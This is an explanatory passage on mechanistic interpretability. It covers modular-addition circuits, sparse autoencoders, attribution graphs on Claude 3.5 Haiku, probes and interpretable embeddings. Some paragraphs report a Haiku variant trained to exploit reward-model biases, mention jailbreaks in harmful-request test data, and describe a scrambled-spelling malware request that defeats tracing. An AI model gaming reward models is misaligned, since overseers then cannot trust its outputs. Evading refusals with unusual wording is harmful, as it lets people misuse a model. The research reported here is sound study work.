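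A formula can fit well without describing what the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. These are some of the results:

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron layer that carry the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
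| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the intact network. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

This is strong evidence that the network gets its answers from the five frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it computes cos(w(a + b)) at those frequencies. Most of these ablations act on the neuron layer or the final scores, and would probably give similar results however the earlier parts produced those values. Later researchers disagree mostly about those earlier parts.

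### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could use two measures to track how far the circuit had developed at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies, so it is low when the network can fit those pairs by memorising them.

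| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network's accuracy showed no change. It was still right on the training pairs and wrong on most others, but it relied less and less on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came after the circuit had formed, when the network lost what it had memorised.

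Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. Memorising and rotating both fit the training pairs, but rotating needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. In their experiments, networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and both losses fell together.

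This explanation has also led to successful predictions. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted and then observed "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when trained further on too few examples.

The two loss measures are less useful as a warning of new abilities, because a researcher needs the fully trained network to know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen.

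### Clocks and pizzas

If similar networks solve the same task differently, a researcher can't assume that an explanation of one applies to another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Clock and the Pizza* that this happens even with modular addition. They use the name Clock for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, and report that some networks use a different one, which they call Pizza.

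They found it in a transformer with constant attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight. Such attention can't multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), but it can average the points for a and b. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite. The neurons can then double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The midpoint is nearer the centre of the circle when a and b are far apart, which adds a factor to the score:

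|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With p = 5, for instance, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both give 2. At frequency k = 1, the Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.809 for 3 + 4 but only 0.309 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are further apart on the circle. At k = 2 the two Pizza scores are swapped, so using both frequencies makes up for the low score at each one.

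Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the network with constant attention, for p = 59. After they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they varied the strength of attention, networks with weaker attention tended towards the Pizza algorithm and those with stronger attention towards the Clock.

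Many networks seemed to fit neither description. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One algorithm after all?

Two re-analyses argue that these networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In all of them, the input to a typical first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency, with no products of the two. This suggests that the products in Nanda and colleagues' identities come mainly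 from the neurons' ReLU function rather than from attention.

McCracken and colleagues compare the overall method to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves several candidates, but only one number satisfies both. Frequencies narrow down the answer similarly. In the example with p = 5, the frequency k = 1 counts strongly against 0 and 4, while k = 2 counts strongly against 1 and 3. McCracken and colleagues show mathematically that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of p, and the frequency counts in their trained networks fit this pattern.

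Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. They found that the inputs to the Clock network's neuron layer filled a disc, almost exactly as in the Pizza network. If the Clock network added angles before that layer, the inputs should lie on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

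This is good evidence that the two networks begin in nearly the same way, but their outputs still differed. Zhong and colleagues had used a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that the right answer's score depends less on a − b, and measured 0.85 for the Clock network and 0.17 for the Pizza network. The new networks also trained on 90% of the pairs, rather than the 30% in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, which may affect what they learn. The question remains open, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the Clock as the established explanation of Nanda and colleagues' network.

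How a researcher decomposes networks can also make them look more different than they are. An earlier study of modular multiplication found all frequencies in use, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead describes each number by its exponent as a power of a fixed base, since multiplying powers of the same base means adding their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. In this description the network's method is a version of the Clock, and the apparent disorder came from listing the numbers in their usual order.

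### Is there one true mechanism?

The final step in Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the network scores each candidate answer c with cos(w(a + b − c)), has held up best. Clock and Pizza networks both use this term but multiply it by different factors. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric method in a diffusion model that does the sums with images.

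*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) notes that networks can differ in which frequencies they use and how many, and that the same network adds more if weight decay continues after grokking. The number also depends on the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), ordinarily trained networks needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3.

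A single network may have several explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or ("one or the other, but not both"). The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and individual circuits had several valid interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing a variable in each and patching the matching activations in the network. Both algorithms predicted the network's output every time.

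The task may exaggerate the problem because it has only four possible inputs, and many explanations can fit all four. An explanation of Nanda and colleagues' network has to account for 12,769 pairs and 113 scores for each. But the result still shows that passing an intervention test doesn't make an explanation the only correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that this may be acceptable if the explanation lets people predict or control the network.

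How much the ambiguity matters depends on the claim. The claim that this network adds numbers using waves at five frequencies is well supported. Whether attention or ReLU computes the products matters to someone who wants to edit the attention heads, but not to someone who only wants to predict the network's answers. A claim about "the mechanism" should therefore specify the network and the level of detail, and a claim about networks in general needs evidence from many of them.

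### Predicting unseen inputs

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. Nanda and colleagues' formula meets this standard for modular addition. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on the test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. A single wrong answer would have raised the average loss far above this, so the formula must have been right on all of the roughly 8,900 pairs that were not in the network's training data.

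We can't make this kind of prediction from input attributions. Suppose we use SHAP to explain why a network that gets every sum right for p = 5 answers 2 for 3 + 4. If we know only one of the numbers, all five answers are equally likely, so the probability of 2 stays at 0.2 until we know both. It then rises to 1, and each number gets half of the increase, or 0.4. Every other pair gets the same attributions for its correct answer, and so would a lookup table of all 25 sums, so the attributions don't show whether the network learned a method that would work on pairs missing from its training data. Integrated gradients may assign different values from SHAP, but they also explain only one sum at a time.

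Knowing a network's mechanism is more useful for predicting its mistakes than its correct answers, which we could predict by adding the numbers ourselves. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the Pizza network. According to its algorithm, the network should then fail when a and b were nearly opposite each other on that circle. Accuracy did fall to zero for certain values of a − b, and to 33% overall. As expected, the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

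Nobody can yet give a bank a similar formula for predicting, before anyone applies, which applicants its network will misjudge. Modular addition has an exact rule and a finite list of inputs, yet Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network trained on it. They expect larger models to have more circuits and to need more automated methods. Even their formula covers only new combinations of numbers seen in training. The network has no embedding for a 114th number, so the formula can't be used to predict what it would do with one.

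## How much does mechanistic analysis reveal about large language models?

Researchers can now trace some of the steps behind some of a large language model's answers, but their tools miss a lot, and simpler methods often do better on practical tasks. A large language model has no single rule like modular addition to recover, and nobody can list all its possible inputs, so much of the research has gone into decomposition, the first step of reverse engineering.

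### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are poor units of analysis because so many are polysemantic. Researchers can also misinterpret a neuron if they look at too few texts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay critical of the field, describes a 2021 study of one neuron in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated it most seemed to follow a clear pattern, but on a different dataset the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

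A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the same activations with a much longer list of entries, only a few of which are active at a time. The standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set it out, has two steps. (This is Leo Gao's team at OpenAI, which later built the weight-sparse transformers.)

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

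x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It turns an activation vector x into z, which has one number for each entry in the dictionary. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, so the decoder rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active entries. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the entries' activations, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The language model stays fixed throughout, and nobody has to label any concepts in advance.

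Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries, "French", "payments" and "polite request", with unit-length directions 120° apart. For simplicity, let the encoder take the dot product of x with each direction and ignore the offsets. If a text is only French, and x is two units along the first direction, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. But if a text is French and also about payments, with one unit of each, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction is only half as long as x because the directions are not perpendicular.

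The penalty also makes activations too small. For the text that is only French, with λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the entry's activation is 1.8 instead of the correct 2. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a top-k rule, which needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Many entries also stop activating during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% did so without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest dictionary, which used them.

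The entries come without labels, so a researcher or another language model reads the texts that activate an entry most, proposes a label, and ideally tests whether it predicts the entry's activity on other texts. Labels are often too broad. Gao and colleagues mention an entry that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave the label "stop" a high score because the test mainly rewarded labels for covering the cases where the entry was active and hardly penalised them for covering too much.

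### What the reconstruction loses

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on activations from one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced those activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise caused by setting all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

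A bigger dictionary would reduce the error, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error that includes a part that adding entries cannot remove. With 32 active entries per token, this part is about 20% of the variation in the activations. They suggest that some of it may be unstructured noise.

Low error doesn't guarantee that the entries are the right ones either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on other artificial data in which a top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features with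 k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and nobody can calculate it for a real language model because there is no list of true features to check against.

Two common faults are feature splitting and feature absorption. In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general entry with many specific ones. In absorption, a specific entry takes over some of the cases that a general entry should cover, and the general entry no longer covers them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates absorption with an entry for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

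The sparsity penalty seems to encourage absorption. Suppose "US city" and "New York" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about New York contains one unit of each. Two separate entries would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours it. A researcher who uses the "US city" entry to find texts about US cities will then miss those about New York.

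### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A dictionary lists the features present at one point in the network but doesn't show how the network computes one feature from another. Anthropic's researchers used transcoders to study this computation. In most transformer layers, the attention step comes before a block of neurons that processes each token separately. While an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder predicts a neuron block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the neurons.

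Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the neurons at layer ℓ is:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) holds the directions that those features write to layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training minimises the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 are active per token, and the average error is 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, the error is 11.5% with 88 active features.

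Replacing all the neurons with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, but the readable version still often behaves differently from the real one. The 50% figure isn't comparable with the GPT-4 result, which involved one layer and a different measure.

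To explain the answer to one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They add back each reconstruction error as an unexplained "error node" and copy the original's attention patterns. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the tokens of the prompt. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the later feature's input. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. As with Steerling's residual, adding back the errors guarantees an exact match, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

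### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

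The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals left the Texas features mostly unchanged, but the model no longer named a capital. In the most persuasive test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

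This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues note that their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they rely mainly on the model's answers. Even a correct prediction about the answer can mislead, as in a 2024 case described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, where an intervention changed the answer through a route the model had not previously used.

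Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with interventions more systematically. The strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72, where 1 is perfect) with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. A change had similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

### The other three quarters

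Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes and say that even these show only a small part of what the model does.

One problem with the rest is that the method copies the attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered B because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

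Unusual text causes a different failure. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a problem for using the method for safety, because people who misuse a model have a reason to write in unusual ways.

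The graphs are also hard to read. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even though the default pruning loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand, as they did for "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can often understand a graph in broad terms within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

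### Simple probes do better on known tasks

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this. They compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation vector h, with w and b learned from labelled examples.

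They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), which the training set did not. They expected the SAE to do well on the new prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful entries should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Instead, the linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on the new sources, scoring above 0.999 out of 1. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE entries did nearly as well on prompts like those in training, but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction also scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, or 0.039 lower after the extra training, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

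Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that the SAE may have missed the right concepts and that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

One result favoured the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It had a feature for question marks that separated the two groups of prompts very well, because only the harmless ones contained questions. The team corrected this flaw in the data before the comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws about as well with simple methods. Adding SAE classifiers to a set of ordinary ones also gave them no consistent gain across many datasets. They accept in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that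 a future form of SAE may do better.

SAEs have also done worse at controlling a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark in which researchers made Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, and a similar method using SAE entries scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference.

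These results are a strong reason to try a probe first when someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They are less relevant to finding things nobody has thought of. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simple tools can test a hypothesis about a model, but that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder. A bank could train a probe to detect whether its chatbot represents a customer as angry, but only if someone had thought to look for that.

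### Should researchers aim for full reverse engineering?

An AI Frontiers essay argues that researchers shouldn't try to understand large language models by tracing every internal mechanism, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. An explanation that short could be complete only if the model could be made far smaller, and an incomplete one will leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

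This is a serious objection to the hope of a short, complete account of a whole model, but it matters less for narrower questions. We can learn about one step from the Texas experiment without compressing everything else Haiku can do. The point about unusual cases still applies, though, as the scrambled malware request shows.

The essay also goes too far in claiming that a decade of research has produced roughly no returns, given experiments like the one with Sacramento. The claim is closer to the truth for practical tools, since SAEs have often performed worse than simpler methods. The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns across many neurons without tracing circuits. Its author has worked on this approach. Such work can count as mechanistic by the criteria of Barez and colleagues, because it intervenes on a model's internals. The disagreement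 is therefore partly about how fine-grained an explanation needs to be.

Lamsiyah and colleagues don't reject SAEs, but they make a different criticism, that researchers use one kind of evidence to support another kind of claim. An SAE feature may be accurately labelled but not useful, or useful for steering a model but not part of its normal computation. They recommend starting with a probe or a direct activation direction, and using an SAE when a reusable list of features would help with many questions or with exploration.

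Many researchers have responded to the critics by lowering their goal. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model contains one true set of concepts, but argue that an approximate understanding may be enough to debug a strange failure or detect deception. Barez and colleagues distinguish this "pragmatic" interpretability from the "ambitious" kind, which still aims for complete understanding. The pragmatic approach is easier to judge, because researchers can test whether a method beats the alternatives on a task. But it gives up some of what made mechanistic analysis attractive, since a probe that works on a test may fail on new inputs without anyone knowing why.

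Researchers who keep the ambitious goal can try breaking the model into different kinds of parts. One option is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. This means looking for simpler sets of weights that add up to the originals, with only a few sets needed for any one input. These sets would be parts of the computation itself, whereas SAE entries summarise patterns in the computation's results and may partly reflect the texts used to train the SAE.

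Researchers can also translate activations directly into words. LatentQA, one method that Barez and colleagues cover, fine-tunes a language model to describe them. This avoids labelling millions of entries, but a fluent description can still be wrong. Both approaches need the same kind of testing as the older ones.

### Do the mechanisms hold on new inputs?

An attribution graph is evidence about generalisation only if the same mechanism operates on other prompts, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. Researchers gained satisfying insight into a quarter of the prompts they studied, but that figure does not measure whether the mechanisms they found operate on other prompts.

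Addition is again the best positive example. Ameisen and colleagues examined Haiku's features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one group of features responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the rough size of the answer, and the two groups together lead to 95. The same last-digit features should therefore be active for 16 + 29, and their connections across the whole set of sums were mostly easy to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found some of Haiku's addition features active in different kinds of text that required adding. Part of this mechanism therefore carries over to other contexts, although it is a collection of rough rules rather than a single formula.

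Addition also shows how easily a feature's label can fail on new inputs. From example texts alone, Ameisen and colleagues had thought that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5". It meant "6 plus 9", so their label would wrongly predict that the feature is active for 7 + 8. They caught the mistake because they could check every sum, but no one can check every possible input for a concept like "harmful request".

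Lindsey and colleagues also had some success with behaviour. They studied a version of Haiku trained to exploit known biases in reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They identified features related to these biases and suppressed those features on several prompts. The probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. In answers about law schools, the probability of irrelevant advice to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%. Training had not directly rewarded either habit, so the features affected more than the behaviours rewarded in training. But when the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, most of the influence came from other features.

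Mechanistic analysis has also had clear failures. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work on sentiment circuits in a small Gemma model, where review classification improved by 37 points with one prompt template and only 3 with another. The second template may have left less room for improvement.

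Feature splitting makes generalisation harder to measure. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The model might use twelve different mechanisms, or the transcoder might have split one mechanism into several features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound.

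A search that finds nothing also tells us little. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one is only very modest evidence of safety. If a bank traced ten of its chatbot's answers and saw no sign that the customer's nationality mattered, it would still know little about whether nationality affected other answers.

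## Why is an embedding model hard to make interpretable by design?

A loan model, an image classifier or a language model produces an answer that someone can check, but an embedding model produces only a vector, which becomes useful when someone compares it with other vectors. This creates several obstacles to interpretability by design. The most serious is probably that developers don't know what people will later use the vectors for, so they can't tell which concepts to include. The other obstacles are easier to remove, although removing them has drawbacks.

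### How an embedding model learns

Suppose the bank wants customers to search its help pages by typing a question. The embedding model needs one encoder for questions and another for pages. The two encoders usually share their weights, so a single network processes both kinds of text (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*).

The encoder is normally a transformer, which produces one vector per token. The model then has to reduce these to a single vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. Some models average the token vectors, and others keep only the last one.

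The model compares a question x with a page y by taking the dot product of their vectors, x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, or the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Nearly all leading retrieval models scale their vectors to length 1, which makes the two measures identical.

Training is contrastive. The developer collects questions with pages that answer them, and training makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones. A common loss for this is InfoNCE. With one right page per question, it is:

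L = −(1/M) Σᵢ log [exp(s(qᵢ, dᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(qᵢ, dⱼ)/τ)]

Here M is the number of questions, s is the similarity, and dᵢ is the right page for question qᵢ. The sum over j covers all the pages in the comparison, including the right one. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

Suppose τ is 0.05, the right page has a similarity of 0.8 and the only other page has 0.75. The fraction is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the wrong page's similarity to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.002. The loss depends on the vectors only through their similarities, so what any single coordinate stands for doesn't affect it.

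### The axes have no fixed meaning

Let Q be a rotation, which turns every vector by the same angle around the origin. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so for any two vectors:

(Qx)·(Qy) = x·y

Suppose an embedding has two axes, "sport" and "health". Text A is about both, so its vector is (1, 1), and text B is only about sport, so its vector is (1, 0). Their similarity is 1 + 0, and a reader can see that all of it comes from sport. After a 45-degree rotation, A becomes (0, 1.41) and B becomes (0.71, 0.71). Their similarity is now 0 + 1, which is the same total, but all of it comes from the second axis, which measures sport plus health. The first axis now measures sport minus health. InfoNCE gives both versions the same loss, so training with it does not favour the readable one.

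The proof covers only the loss, so a real training run may still favour some axes. The optimiser Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it doesn't treat all rotations alike. A ReLU also acts on one coordinate at a time. If the network ended in a ReLU, the rotation above would be impossible, because it moves a text only about health from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU can't output a negative number. But an axis that training favours doesn't have to match a concept that people have a word for.

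In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) tested how coherent the axes of a dense embedding were. For each axis, they took the ten photograph captions with the highest values and measured how similar they were to one another. The average score was about −3, where scores closer to zero mean greater similarity. Random pairs of captions scored −3.12, so the axes were barely more coherent than chance. This is only indirect evidence about current models, because the network was small and learned to reproduce sentences instead of matching pairs.

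A developer can remove the obstacle by adding a training condition that rotation would violate. Trifonov and colleagues tried sparsity, and rewriting the dense vectors as sparse ones improved the score to −2.86. If a text C that is only about health joins A and B, the absolute values of the coordinates add up to 4 on the original axes and 4.24 on the rotated ones, so a sparsity penalty on this sum favours the original axes. Without C, the sums are 3 and 2.83, and the penalty favours the mixed axes. Sparsity therefore picks out particular axes, but whether they are readable depends on which subjects occur together in the texts. If people can write the questions, training each coordinate to answer one of them is a more direct solution.

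Even the similarity score may be less meaningful than it looks. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommendation models, which predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose a user has the vector (1, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, 0). The predicted scores are 2 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0.71. If we double the second coordinate of both films and halve the user's, the scores stay the same, but the cosine falls to 0.45. If we instead divide the films' second coordinate by ten and multiply the user's by ten, the cosine rises to 0.995. One of the two training objectives that Steck and colleagues examined allows any such rescaling, so the cosine between two films is arbitrary. The other prevents this by penalising the size of the user and item vectors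 separately.

Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but proved the result only for linear models. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem disappears if the vectors have length 1 during training, as they do in most contrastive text models. His proof overlooks some special cases, such as films whose coordinates are all equal in size, but a large and varied collection would rule these out. His argument doesn't give the axes meaning, though, because, as he points out, no direction on a sphere is special, so the vectors can still be rotated.

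### Nobody knows what the vectors will be for

Comparing the X-ray bottleneck's accuracy with that of an ordinary network could show whether its ten concepts were enough. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes choosing concepts that are both meaningful to people and sufficient for the task as a central practical difficulty even for classifiers. An embedding model has no single task against which a developer could check the list of concepts.

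The training pairs provide only a narrow goal. A bank might train an embedding model to match complaints with help pages and later use it to find angry customers, group complaints by branch or look for signs of fraud. If the concept list covers only banking products, an angry complaint and a polite one about the same product get the same vector, so no later search can separate them.

People also use embedding models to find increasingly varied kinds of similarity. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko et al., 2025) mentions one benchmark that requires finding programming problems that can be solved with the same technique, and another with requests such as novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand. A list of topics would be little help in matching the programming problems.

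One response is to make the list very long. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) built embeddings whose coordinates are answers to yes/no questions. They divided about 6.8 million texts into clusters, split these into smaller clusters, and had a language model write questions that distinguish each cluster from the others. Successive levels of this hierarchy have 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions.

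Oda and colleagues say that it was unclear how many questions general-purpose tasks need. In their tests on rating similarity, grouping texts and retrieval, going from 3,462 to 13,914 questions improved performance only slightly. This suggests that a few thousand questions are enough to get most of the method's benefit on such tasks. But benchmarks are weak evidence about performance in unknown uses. One benchmark that Weller and colleagues describe has 3,357 queries with 20 relevant documents each, so it tests at most 3,357 of the about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 in its collection of 325,000 documents.

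Opitz and colleagues think question-based embeddings don't yet fully match ordinary ones, and suggest this is probably because it is hard to find questions that work across many kinds of text. This is plausible, but nobody has proved that every list of questions of manageable length must fail. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling, hope to extend their concept vocabulary from over a hundred thousand entries to millions. That many might cover most uses, but no person could check them all.

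Dense embeddings also compress a text into a fixed number of coordinates, so they aren't sufficient for every future use either. Their advantage is that training can keep any useful pattern in the data, including patterns nobody has named. A developer could add unnamed coordinates to a readable embedding to capture such patterns, but those coordinates would make part of each similarity score unreadable, as a side channel does in a classifier.

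The easiest way to remove this obstacle is to give up generality. If the bank only wants to match complaints with help pages, it can write a list for that purpose and test it. This would give it a readable embedding for that job, but it would have to test the list again before using it for another.

### More concepts than dimensions

Most embeddings have between a few hundred and a few thousand dimensions. A developer can't give each of 13,914 questions its own axis in a vector of 1,024 numbers. A dense model uses superposition to represent more features than it has dimensions, but then a single coordinate no longer has a single meaning.

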